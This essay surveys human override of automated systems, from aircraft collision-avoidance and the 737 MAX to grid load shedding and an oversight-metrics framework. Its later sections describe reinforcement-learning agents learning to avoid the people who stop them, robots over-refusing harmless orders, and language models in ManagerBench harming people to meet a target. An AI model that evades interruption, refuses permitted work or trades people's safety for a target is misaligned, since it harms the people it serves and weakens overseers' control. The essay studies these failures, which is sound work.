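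Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots since late 2014. The head of its Israeli division gave the same figures as minimums in NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The article also reports that Israel will soon install the system on its F-16s. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s. Aviation Week reported in September 2026 that the US Navy was about to fit Auto GCAS to its Super Hornets and Growlers.

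Pilots may come to rely on the system. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots, who trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots also liked two arrows on the display that move toward each other as an automatic recovery approaches. Lyons and colleagues warn that a pilot could use those arrows to fly closer to the ground than before. The designers aimed to prevent up to 98 percent of the kinds of crash in past records, so the system will sometimes fail to protect a pilot who treats it as a combat tool.

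Auto GCAS also has a simpler task than most coordinators, because terrain is fixed and mapped. In 2017, AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, flight-tested a version that also avoids other aircraft. It was ready for use except for the lack of a suitable data link for aircraft to share their positions. A system that coordinates drivers or warehouse workers has the same problem, and it can't make them broadcast their intentions.

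### Warnings and the Überlingen collision

A warning takes less control from the pilot than an automatic intervention does, but it works only if the pilot responds. Niedober and colleagues report that terrain warnings greatly reduced crashes into the ground across aviation, but a military review in 2005–06 found that the rate for fighters had not improved, despite several warning systems. Pilots switched off warnings that came too often. An unconscious pilot couldn't respond, and a disoriented one might respond wrongly.

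Airliners carry a system called TCAS that warns of other aircraft. If two are on course to collide, it tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. On July 1, 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging near Überlingen in southern Germany when an air traffic controller told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, TCAS told them to climb and the cargo crew to descend. The Russian crew kept following the controller, who didn't know what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided about 35 seconds later, killing all 71 people aboard.

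The German investigators found that the international rules didn't make clear enough which instruction took priority. Under the current rules, pilots must follow TCAS even when a controller says otherwise. This is a sensible exception to human authority, because TCAS coordinates the two aircraft directly and each crew relies on the other to comply. If one pilot does something else, the aircraft can collide even though the coordinated maneuver would have worked.

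Pilots still don't always follow TCAS instructions as intended. In 2007, Kuchar and Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported on how pilots near Boston had responded to them. Only 13 percent responded as quickly and strongly as the system's designers had assumed. Another 63 percent moved in the right direction but too slowly or gently, and 24 percent went the opposite way. The 24 percent isn't a rate of dangerous mistakes, because some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to follow the instruction. But the results show that designers can't count on a prompt response, even from professionals trained to give one.

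Airbus has since offered an autopilot mode that flies the TCAS maneuver if the crew does nothing. The pilot can still disconnect it, so the crew keeps the final say.

### Pilots against the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the automatic action is wrong. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The original version relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the active sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

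The pilots had two ways to counter MCAS. A switch on the control wheel moved the nose back up, but if the false reading continued, MCAS acted again five seconds after the pilot released the switch. The Lion Air crew countered it more than 20 times. Two other switches cut power to the motor that MCAS used. The Ethiopian crew used them, but then couldn't turn the backup wheel by hand at the speed they were flying. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

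| | Auto GCAS | MCAS, original version |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Just before a crash becomes unavoidable | Whenever one sensor reads too high |
| How it ends | Returns control after one recovery | Repeats while the reading lasts |
| What pilots knew | Demonstrations, training and a display cue | Nothing in the flight manual before the first crash |
| Effect of a false trigger | A brief, unwanted climb | A dive the crew has to keep fighting |

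Boeing assumed in its safety assessment that pilots would recognize and counter a false activation within about four seconds. US accident investigators found that the company's simulator tests left out the other alarms that a bad sensor would set off at the same time. The real crews had to diagnose the fault while the control column shook and the speed readings conflicted. An aircraft manufacturers' association reviewed the recommendations made after the crashes (GAMA, 2023). The review's main topics include assumptions about flight crews, pilot response time and the choice of representative pilots.

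Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once for each event, and can't push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up. The last change matters most for human override, because it works even if the pilot never knows what is wrong. Any machine that can override a person should have a similar limit on its force.

### Automatic load shedding

On a power grid, automatic protection may cut off people who have done nothing wrong. Generators and demand have to stay in balance. If a large power plant fails, the remaining generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls. Before other plants respond, it falls at roughly this rate:

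fall in frequency per second = normal frequency × missing share of power / (2 × H)

H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in the spinning generators could supply their full output. Suppose the normal frequency is 60 hertz, H is 4 seconds, and the grid suddenly loses 10 percent of its power. The frequency then falls by 0.75 hertz per second and reaches 59.3 hertz in just under a second. If it keeps falling, more generators disconnect to protect themselves, and the whole grid can black out.

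Automatic load shedding prevents this by disconnecting blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls to preset levels. It usually relies on simple relays, not AI. On August 9, 2019, after several generators in Great Britain failed in quick succession, relays cut off about 1.1 million customers, who accounted for roughly 5 percent of demand. All of them had power again within about 45 minutes.

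Nobody could have asked those customers first, and letting each one refuse would have defeated the purpose. The case for intervention is very strong because the alternative is a blackout that includes the people who refused. Fairness still matters, and engineers can plan for it by choosing which areas lose power first, rotating them, and keeping hospitals connected. Newcastle Airport lost power in the 2019 event, which suggests that someone should have checked the list of protected sites more carefully.

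### The Colorado thermostats

In Colorado, the utility Xcel Energy paid customers $100 at sign-up and $25 a year to let it adjust their air conditioning when electricity demand was high. Customers could normally override the utility's settings, but on August 30, 2022, during what the utility called an energy emergency, many found their thermostats locked.

Xcel confirmed to Denver7, a local television station, that about 22,000 customers had lost control for hours. It said this was the first time in the program's six years that customers couldn't override the setting. Some customers reported indoor temperatures as high as 88 degrees Fahrenheit, but their readings don't show how hot a typical home became.

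Xcel's defense was that customers had volunteered and accepted payment, and that an unexpected outage had left the system short of power on a hot day. A few hours of discomfort is also better than a blackout, which would have stopped the air conditioners completely. These reasons justify the program better than they justify removing the opt-out. If each home saved 1 kilowatt, the program saved 22 megawatts in total. If a fifth of the homes would otherwise have opted out, locking the thermostats accounted for only about 4 of those megawatts.

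The lock also applied regardless of why people might have refused. Someone with a heart condition has a much stronger claim to override it than someone who just wants a cooler room, and the utility couldn't tell them apart. It could at least have allowed overrides for medical need.

### Why a learning system may avoid being stopped

People can also intervene by stopping a machine, but this override can become less effective over time if the machine learns from being stopped. Many reinforcement-learning systems estimate each action's value from its past results. If people often stop a robot in one aisle, the robot receives less reward there and may learn to use another aisle, even if it has no goal of escaping human control.

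Orseau and Armstrong introduced the idea of safe interruptibility in 2016. An agent, meaning a system that learns by acting, is safely interruptible if it eventually learns the same behavior as it would have without any interruptions. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, explain that some common methods already have this property for a single agent. One is Q-learning, which updates the value of an action like this:

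new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (reward + γ × value of the best next action)

The learning rate α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and γ sets how much future rewards count. The formula uses the estimated value of the best available next action, even if a person prevents the robot from taking it.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for finishing a trip through aisle A, 4 for being stopped there, and 8 for taking aisle B. A shift lead stops half of the trips through A. Q-learning still values entering A at 10, because it uses the value of the best next action, which is to carry on. A related method, SARSA, uses the action that actually comes next, so it values A at 7 on average and sends the robot down B, where the shift lead isn't watching.

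The theory behind the guarantee lets the agent ignore some interruptions early on so that it still tries every action often enough. That would be unacceptable in an emergency stop. In one version, the probability of obeying at step t is 1 − c/log(t). With c = 1, it is about 86 percent after 1,000 steps and 93 percent after a million. El Mhamdi and colleagues chose this slow schedule for the worst case, in which someone tries to stop every agent at every step, and expect faster ones to work in practice. Training of this kind should still take place in a simulator, and the stop button on a real floor should cut the power every time.

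### Discarding interrupted experience

In a system with several agents, one agent can learn from interruptions to another. El Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of Adam and Bob, who each ride in a self-driving car on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam sometimes takes over and brakes, but not when Bob's car is close behind, because he fears a collision. Braking delays both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow closely, which keeps Adam from braking. When Adam later wants to slow down for snow, his override still works mechanically, but he doesn't dare use it.

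If each agent can observe what all the others do, a method like Q-learning is enough to prevent this kind of bias. But tracking every combination of actions takes too much computation for a large fleet, so agents often learn only from their own actions. An agent may then attribute a bad result to its own action when the cause was a person stopping another machine.

The fix is to signal every agent whenever anyone interrupts one of them, and to discard that step from all the agents' learning. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the remaining experience represents the environment the same way it would if interruptions had never been possible. Their proof covers agents that store their estimates in a table, and they leave neural networks, which most modern systems use, to future work.

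Discarding experience becomes expensive in a large fleet. If each robot has a 0.1 percent chance of interruption at any step, the chance that someone interrupts at least one of m robots is

1 − 0.999^m

A warehouse with 1,000 robots would discard 63 percent of their experience, and one with 3,000 would discard 95 percent. Discarding only the experience of robots near the one that stopped would make more sense, although the proof doesn't cover that version.

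The proof also assumes that the decision to interrupt depends on the situation and the action, not on how the action turned out. But operators often press stop because something has just gone wrong. Suppose robots cross a busy junction 100 times. Ninety crossings are worth 5 each, and ten end in near-collisions worth −50 each. The true average is −0.5. If staff press stop after eight of the near-collisions and the software discards those crossings, the rest average 3.8. The junction looks better than a safe detour worth 2, so the robots will keep using it.

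A robot shouldn't learn from a stop to avoid the person with the button, but the stop should stay in the record because it may be the best evidence that the robot's objective or map is wrong. A company should keep interrupted steps out of automatic learning and have people review them before the next version goes into service. This matters even for a coordinator that doesn't learn while it runs, because its logs often become training data for its successor.

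### A right to override

In all these cases, an operator or a user holds the override. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) proposes extending it to a city's residents, who are affected by automated grids, heating systems and traffic signals but usually cannot pause them. Any resident could request an override, and three levels of authority could order one.

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
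|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator stop | Duty engineer | Immediate risk to safety or the system | 4 hours |
| 2. Municipal pause | Designated city official | Measures of fairness, access or service cross agreed limits | 72 hours |
| 3. Civic board hold | Standing board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic harm | 30 days |

An engineer can stop the algorithm before all the evidence is in, but the stop is logged for review. A hold by the board requires public notice and a plan to fix the problem. The four-hour limit on an engineer's stop makes sense because it prevents an emergency measure from quietly becoming permanent. It also needs an exception for longer faults, because an algorithm that is still dangerous shouldn't restart by default.

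The proposal ties overrides to measured triggers. One is a disparity ratio:

disparity = (harm to a group / its normal use) / (harm to everyone else / their normal use)

The suggested limit is 1.2, so a protected group could lose at most 20 percent more of its power than others do. The other suggested triggers are a predicted hazard rate of one in 10,000 hours, 30 minutes a day without accessible service, and a service quality level that each city would choose. Mushkani presents these numbers as illustrations for cities to debate.

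An override switches the system to a simpler, safe fallback mode that engineers have tested. The power grid rotates outages but exempts clinics and elevators. Occupied buildings stay between 20 and 24 degrees Celsius. Traffic signals switch to fixed timing, with a walk signal in every cycle and no more than 60 seconds of red for pedestrians. Testing these modes in advance addresses a serious objection to overrides, that stopping a complex system may be more dangerous than leaving it running.

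Mushkani claims to prove that if the fallback for power keeps the disparity below the limit at each step, it also does so over any period. The proof is wrong. Suppose protected customers need 10 megawatt-hours in each of two hours, while everyone else needs 10 in the first and 90 in the second. The fallback cuts everyone's power by half in the first hour and by nothing in the second. Both groups lose the same share in the first hour, so the ratio is 1. But over both hours, protected customers lose 25% of their power (5 of 20 megawatt-hours) and the others lose 5% (5 of 100), so the ratio is 5. The system needs to check the running total as well as each step.

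### What the three simulations found

Mushkani tested the idea in three simulations on synthetic data. The first modeled a day of power shortages, with a controller that minimized a weighted cost, which disadvantaged customers with medical or accessibility needs. The second modeled a community center that turned its heating down at 8 p.m. although older people stayed until 10. The third modeled a grid of 16 intersections whose signals favored vehicle flow.

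| Measure | Before | With override |
|---|---|---|
| Power lost by protected customers | 49.72 MWh | 14.22 MWh |
| Power lost by other customers | 26.78 MWh | 62.29 MWh |
| Disparity ratio | 5.61 | 0.69 |
| Hours of discomfort for older people | 2 | 0 |
| Energy used by the building | 6,920.5 kWh | 6,997.5 kWh |
| Median pedestrian wait | 90.4 s | 55.9 s |
| Mean vehicle delay | 48.2 s | 54.2 s |
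| Mean deviation from the bus schedule's spacing | 1.59 min | 0.87 min |

The drawbacks are small in two of the cases. The building used about 1 percent more energy. At the intersections, the median pedestrian wait fell by 34.5 seconds and the mean by 48.2 seconds, while vehicles waited 6.0 seconds more on average. Based on the means, the change saves time overall unless there are more than about eight vehicles for each pedestrian. In the power case, protecting one group left the total loss unchanged but more than doubled other customers' share of it. That may be right when the protected group depends on medical equipment.

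The simulations are better evidence for the fallback modes than for the right to override. The software switched modes when a measure crossed its limit, so no official had to notice the problem, weigh the evidence or face pressure to leave the system alone. The original controllers were also easy to improve on. A signal controller required to keep pedestrian waits under 60 seconds might have done as well without an override. Mushkani acknowledges that real residents and officials could also use overrides strategically. For example, drivers on one street might try to get a signal plan paused because it favors the next street.

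An override right is most valuable for harms that nobody thought to measure, because designers can build known harms into the system's objective. Mushkani's second and third levels require evidence from an agreed measure, so they would be slow to catch a new kind of harm. The board should be able to order a short hold based on credible complaints while it works out what to measure.

### What Article 14 requires

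Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include safety components in the management of road traffic and in the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing them must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for problems, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on automated advice. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, and to bring the system to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

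Article 14 was due to apply from August 2, 2026. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed it to December 2, 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to separate safety laws, so Article 14 does not directly govern a robotaxi's driving software.

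Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the law permits fully automated operation, without a person approving every action, and that oversight can include built-in limits the system can't override. A relay that disconnects customers within a fraction of a second could therefore be part of a lawful system, as long as people can supervise it and change its settings.

Article 14 protects the authority of the people an organization assigns to oversee its system, but it gives no stop button to a pedestrian who waits too long at a crossing or a householder with a locked thermostat. Mushkani's proposal is meant to fill that gap, and a city could adopt much of it through its supplier contracts, without a new law.

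### Whether people can intervene in time

Critics argue that human oversight is mostly fiction because machines act faster than people can follow. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, lists machine-speed decisions, unsafe handovers and people's tendency to accept automated advice among the things that prevent timely intervention. In the review's example, an attacker corrupts the documents that an AI assistant uses, and a busy grid operator accepts the assistant's plausible but unsafe recommendation.

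An override can work only if

time available > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

The answer therefore depends on how much time the task gives people to act. Nobody can stop a frequency collapse that takes one second, and an unconscious pilot can't do anything in four seconds. At Überlingen, half a minute was enough for the cargo crew to follow an instruction, but not for anyone to resolve a conflict between two instructions. An engineer with 12 minutes to relieve an overloaded line can compare several plans. If a traffic signal makes pedestrians wait too long, the problem will last long enough for even a board that meets monthly to help.

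The objection is right about the fastest decisions, where people have to exercise control in advance by setting the limits, testing the fallback and choosing who bears the burden. It doesn't justify removing overrides from slower decisions. It also counts against designs that rely on a person to stop a fast failure, as Boeing's did. The US rule on autopilots, *14 C.F.R. § 25.1329*, bars dangerous loads and deviations even after a malfunction, but it assumes that the pilot starts to correct the problem, and the reliability of that assumption depends on how well it has been tested.

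Even people who have enough time to intervene may lose the skill to do so. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports an aviation safety committee's warning that reliance on autopilot and fading hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. People get less practice as automation improves. Operators therefore need to run the system by hand regularly, even when the automation is working well, although this sacrifices some efficiency.

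It is also hard to know when to hand control back. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, model an AI agent whose errors make further errors more likely:

error rate now = baseline rate + the fading effects of past errors

Suppose the baseline is 0.1 errors an hour. Each error raises the rate by 0.5 an hour, and that increase halves every hour. Right after one error, the rate is six times the baseline. If nobody steps in, that error leads to about 2.6 more on average, including the errors that those cause in turn. After three hours without another error, the rate is down to about 0.16 an hour. If a supervisor takes over at the first error and hands back control an hour later, the rate at that point is still 3.5 times the baseline.

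Yan and colleagues found some support for this pattern in records of AI coding agents, where knowing about earlier errors improved predictions of later ones. In their synthetic experiments, a learned policy for switching control between the human and the AI did better than leaving either in charge throughout. They assume that the supervisor sees each error immediately, and note that delays could let errors build up before anyone takes over. Errors in infrastructure may not follow the same pattern, but the model gives operators a reason to keep control for a while after a fault seems to have passed, especially if they don't yet know what caused it.

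## Measuring override behavior

A company that lets its staff override its software, or its software overrule its staff, needs to find out how well each uses that power. The easiest number to collect is the override rate, the share of decisions overruled. It is of little use on its own because it doesn't show whether those decisions were bad.

### Missed and needless overrides

Every decision falls into one of four groups:

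| | Override was warranted | Override was not warranted |
|---|---|---|
| Someone overrode | Correct override | Needless override |
| Nobody overrode | Missed override | Correct restraint |

The table works equally well for an engineer who rejects a grid plan, a car that brakes for its driver and a robot that declines an order. Two rates summarize it:

missed override rate = missed overrides / all cases in which an override was warranted

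needless override rate = needless overrides / all cases in which it was not

Response time and recovery time also matter. Response time runs from when an override becomes warranted until someone acts. Recovery time runs from the override until the system is working safely again, either normally or in its safe fallback state.

Suppose a warehouse coordinator makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them bad, and two shift leads each review all of them.

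| | Shift lead A | Shift lead B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 2% | 7% |
| Bad decisions overruled | 10 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Good decisions overruled | 10 of 950 | 25 of 950 |
| Missed override rate | 80% | 10% |
| Needless override rate | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Mistakes that remain | 50 | 30 |

A missed 40 bad decisions and spoiled 10 good ones, which leaves as many mistakes as the coordinator would have made alone. A manager who compared only the override rates might still praise A for working smoothly with the software and ask B to interfere less.

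*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes three increasingly demanding ways in which oversight can reduce harm. In a handover, people take control when the AI fails. In error detection, they notice bad output and decide whether to overrule it. In synergy, people and AI do better together than either would alone. B reaches synergy if she would have made more than 30 mistakes without the software. A doesn't, because the coordinator does just as well without him.

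Whether an override was warranted should depend on what someone could have known at the time. Suppose people are supposed to intervene when the probability of harm is at least 5 percent, and a shift lead stops the robots on several occasions when the chance of a collision is 10 percent. All of her stops were correct by that standard, but if her company judges them by outcomes, about 90 percent will count as needless because no collision would have happened anyway.

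Average response times can mislead because they leave out missed overrides. Suppose ten engineers each have 12 minutes to deal with an overloaded line. Six act in time, after an average of 4 minutes, and four never act. The 4-minute average sounds excellent, but the share who acted before the deadline, 60 percent, is a much better measure.

### What would have happened otherwise

The table is hard to fill in because an override removes the evidence of whether it was needed. If a shift lead stops a robot, nobody finds out whether it would have hit the worker. This counterfactual problem affects needless overrides more than missed ones, because a needless override looks like a successful one, while a missed override often ends in a visible accident.

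Comparing failure rates with and without an override can make overrides look harmful, because people tend to override in the hard cases. Suppose a grid engineer overrules the software only when the chance of a failure is 20 percent, and her override halves that chance. Failures then follow 10 percent of her overrides but only 2 percent of the easy cases she leaves alone. Someone reading the log could conclude that her overrides make failures five times as likely.

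One remedy is simulation replay, which restores the situation just before the override and runs it forward without one. *A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes a simulated copy of British airspace in which qualified controllers can watch, question, interrupt and replay traffic that an AI agent is handling. The simulation runs individual sectors about 50 times faster than real time, so it could replay a half-hour incident 100 times in an hour. Many runs give a probability of harm, which the threshold requires. But the replay will get the counterfactual wrong if the simulated people don't react to machines as real people would, and erratic people are the hardest to simulate.

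In shadow operation, the coordinator receives live data and logs what it would do, but controls nothing. This shows where the software and the staff disagree, at almost no risk. It doesn't show who was right, because only the staff's choice took effect. After the first disagreement, conditions on the real floor also start to differ from those the software would have produced. A company can also do the reverse, letting the automation run while an experienced operator privately records what she would have done.

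A randomized trial is the only one of these methods that compares real outcomes with and without an intervention. A company should not randomly ignore emergency stops, but it can randomize less dangerous things, such as which warnings an operator sees or how long the system waits before it steps in. The Alibaba experiment, for example, randomly assigned orders to the old or the new packing algorithm.

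Trials are impractical for measuring rare accidents because they require too many cases. If a harm normally occurs in 10 percent of cases, a trial needs about 430 cases in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that a change halves its rate. If the harm occurs in 2 of every 10,000 cases, the trial needs about 235,000 in each group. Trials are therefore better suited to common, mild problems such as delay, and replay to rare, severe ones. Shadow operation is most useful for finding the disagreements worth replaying.

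Testers can avoid the counterfactual problem by writing the cases themselves. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends slipping known-bad outputs and replays of near misses into the requests that people review, to measure how many they catch. For a real past case, experts work out the right answer with enough time and resources, and testers then check whether staff reach it under their normal workload. The software must cancel any planted action that someone approves.

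Expert judges can grade machines in a similar way. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026), human instructors assess AI agents on a simulator course that a regulator has certified for trainee controllers. An instructor can mark a decision as poor even if the aircraft happened to stay apart.

### Robots that refuse orders

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built EED Gym, short for Empathic Ethical Disobedience, a simulation that tests when a robot should refuse an order. Each order is safe or risky, and the robot has only a noisy estimate of the risk. It chooses among seven actions:

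1. Comply.
2. Refuse without a reason.
3. Refuse with a neutral explanation.
4. Refuse with an explanation that expresses concern.
5. Refuse and offer a safer alternative.
6. Ask for clarification, which halves the noise in its next risk estimate.
7. Propose an alternative without refusing first.

The robots trained with four simulated personas and were then tested with three new ones, including Unpredictable-Detached, whose settings are milder than its name suggests. In this simulation, a persona's impatience sets how noisy the robot's risk estimate is, and Unpredictable-Detached is less impatient than any persona used in training. Its lower consistency affects how its mood and trust develop, but not which orders it gives. The tests also added disturbances, such as extra noise, and the published results average over all three new personas, so they can't show how the robots performed with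 the unpredictable one.

Kuzmenko and Shvai compared four versions of the same reinforcement-learning method, two of which had safety features. One used a mask to remove "comply" from the robot's options when the risk was high. The other set a limit on violations and enforced it by adjusting a penalty during training. The unsafe rate is the share of risky orders that the robot obeyed and that then caused harm.

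| Training | Unsafe rate, familiar personas | Unsafe rate, new personas | Refusals per episode, familiar | Refusals per episode, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Standard, with memory | 1.9% | 11.4% | 16.6 | 25.5 |
| Mask | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| Limit on violations | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 |

With new personas and disturbances, every robot refused far more often but still caused more harm. These figures contradict the abstract's claim that the mask eliminated unsafe compliance.

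The robots with safety features were somewhat more cautious. With familiar personas, the robot with a limit on violations refused 19 percent more often than the standard one, but its unsafe rate was only slightly lower, at 1.5 percent compared with 1.7 percent. Kuzmenko and Shvai conclude that this method tends to over-refuse. However, the differences are small and come from five training runs of each type.

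A simple rule of refusing any order whose estimated risk exceeded a fixed threshold led to 10.6 refusals per episode, 9 percent of them unjustified. A standard trained robot in the same test refused 19.2 times per episode, and 22 percent of those refusals were unjustified. The robot therefore made about four needless refusals per episode instead of one, but its unsafe rate was 0.5 percent instead of 25.8 percent. The extra refusals are worthwhile if the orders could injure someone.

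The unsafe rate leaves out risky orders that the robot obeyed without causing harm, so it does not measure how often the robot missed an override. In one of the disturbed conditions, only 10 percent of obeyed risky orders lead to harm, so a robot that obeyed every order there would have an unsafe rate of about 10 percent, similar to the averages for the trained robots.

The definition of a justified refusal is also questionable, because it depends on the person's trust and mood as well as the risk. Kuzmenko and Shvai write that low trust raises the refusal threshold and so makes refusal more likely. But if a robot refuses when the risk exceeds a threshold, raising the threshold should make refusal less likely. A test for infrastructure should define a justified refusal by the risk alone and measure people's reactions separately.

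The most useful finding for a coordinator may be that the standard robot was safer when it could ask for clarification or propose an alternative. When Kuzmenko and Shvai removed those options, its unsafe rate with familiar personas rose from 1.7 to 5.0 percent. The score for how closely its refusals matched the justified ones fell from 0.81 to 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match.

In one survey, 54 people, mostly young Ukrainians, rated robots in ten written scenarios. On a seven-point scale, trust averaged 2.8 for robots that obeyed and more than 6 for those that refused with concern or offered an alternative. Every scenario involved a clearly risky order, so the ratings don't show how people react when a robot refuses a harmless one, which is when over-caution is most likely to annoy them.

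### Test environments for grids, railways and air traffic

AI4REALNET, a European research project, develops and tests AI for infrastructure that people traditionally operate. The project's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* lists six use cases based on what network operators need. The project tests them in open simulators, using Grid2Op for power grids, Flatland for railways and BlueSky for air traffic.

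CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project's work up to September 2025, describes an evaluation plan with 12 scenarios and 62 performance measures. Separate programs imitate cyberattacks and equipment failures, and the project measures how well the system recovers. Its human-centered measures include operators' workload, their trust in the AI, how usable they find it, and its effect on their learning and autonomy over time. Operators work with the AI through a shared platform called InteractiveAI. Another module uses physiological data to estimate an operator's stress and mental performance in real time.

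Measures of an operator's stress and trust in the software don't show whether her decisions were right. A stressed engineer may correctly reject a bad plan that a relaxed one who trusts the software might approve. Stress readings could help explain why someone missed an override, but they are also sensitive personal data that an employer could misuse.

Results on overrides are still missing. The CORDIS report describes new tools and methods and mentions an AI agent that outperformed others in simulation, but it gives no figures for missed overrides, needless overrides or response times. AI4REALNET's *Evaluation and test protocols* describes two planned validation campaigns, which could supply these figures.

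Published tests in Grid2Op have mostly focused on AI agents. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025) measured how long an AI agent could keep a small simulated grid running while another program disturbed it. At one level of disturbance, the agent lasted about 95 percent as long as it did undisturbed. This is a useful measure of robustness, but the test did not include a human operator.

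Testers could measure overrides fairly easily with the same simulator. A tester could save the state of the grid, show an engineer a plan with a planted fault, and record whether and when she rejects it. The tester could then run the simulation twice from that state, once with her choice and once with the plan. If the tester also included sound plans, the results would complete the table of four outcomes, and the counterfactual for each decision would be known.

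### Testing the gate and the person separately

An approval gate holds a machine's action until a person approves it. It fails if it lets an unapproved action through or if the person approves a bad one.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test a software layer that checks each action a robot proposes, monitors the robot while it acts, and stops or reverses the action if something goes wrong. In 1,000 trials, it blocked 490 of 507 unauthorized actions and none of the 493 authorized ones. In a separate test of riskier actions in spaces shared with people, it blocked every request that lacked human approval. All such requests went ahead when the researchers removed the layer.

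No people took part in that test, because the simulation decided at random whether a request had approval. The 100 percent figure therefore shows that the gate works as intended. It doesn't show whether a supervisor would approve the right actions, which Qin and colleagues leave to a future study with people.

The monitoring results also need to be read with caution. The software detected 61.3 percent of violations that began after an action had started, but each detection was decided at random, using odds the researchers had set in advance. The software recovered from 90.7 percent of failures, in an average of 0.17 seconds.

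The software detected only 24.8 percent of cases in which a person came too close to the robot. Qin and colleagues explain that, by design, it monitors for people only where it expects to share space with them. This is dangerous for infrastructure, because a visitor who opens the wrong warehouse door will appear where nobody expects her, so sensors that detect people should work everywhere.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or deny 12 requests from an AI office assistant. Half of the requests were harmful. In one example, the user has told the assistant to send an auditor only summary totals, but the assistant copies the raw invoices into a report and asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name looks normal, so the request seems harmless to anyone who doesn't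 know what happened earlier.

Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests denied | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 s |
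| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 s |

The second column shows the rate of missed overrides, and the third shows the rate of needless ones. Better information cut missed overrides by more than half, but needless overrides rose. Most of the drop in missed overrides came from giving people more facts. The extra benefit of stating the combined effect could be due to chance.

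The two studies measured different tasks, but combining their figures shows why both tests matter. If the gate and the person fail independently,

share of bad actions that go ahead = 1 − (share the gate holds) × (share the person rejects)

In the runs by Qin and colleagues, the gate held an average of 96.2 percent of bad actions. If a gate performs at that rate and reviewers see only a short description, 57 percent of bad actions still go ahead. A perfect gate would reduce this to 55 percent, while keeping the imperfect gate and giving reviewers the best screen would reduce it to 27 percent. A company that tested only the gate would miss the larger improvement from giving reviewers a better screen.

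These volunteers probably did better than a real operator would, since half of the requests they reviewed were harmful and they made only 12 decisions. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, an operator with the best screen and the same error rates would deny about 187 harmless requests for each harmful one she caught. Reviewing all 1,000 would take her roughly nine hours, and she would probably stop reading carefully long before the end.

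*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) contrasts a system that sends its reviewer about five actions a day with one that sends about five hundred. People may also turn the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents that work with people's files. In 80 of them, a contributing cause was that the user had allowed actions to go ahead without review. Tests of human approval should therefore run for whole shifts, at the rate of requests that staff will face.

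Automatic protection is better for violations that software can recognize reliably, and it would leave people time for the cases that depend on context. The monitoring software behind the best screen detected 89.2 percent of violations in a separate test. When it blocked actions without asking anyone, the share of attempts that caused harm fell from 43.3 to 5.0 percent for one AI agent.

### Language models with a target to meet

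Language models are starting to do some of a dispatcher's work. *LLM-Enabled UAV Dispatch* (2026), a survey of research on drone fleets, describes models that summarize the state of the fleet, look up rules, compare assignments and explain routes to an operator. A model in this role might sacrifice people's safety or choices to meet a target.

*ManagerBench* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 2,440 invented management decisions in 11 fields, including transportation. In most scenarios, one option meets the model's target but harms people, while the other protects them but leads to worse performance. In a control set, meeting the target damages only cheap objects such as furniture, so a model that still refuses is being too cautious. The researchers also repeated the test with an instruction that only the goal mattered.

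| Model | Avoided harming people | Met its target when only objects were at risk | Avoided harming people when told only the goal mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 97% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56% | 85% | 1% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 87% | 44% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96% | 13% | 90% |

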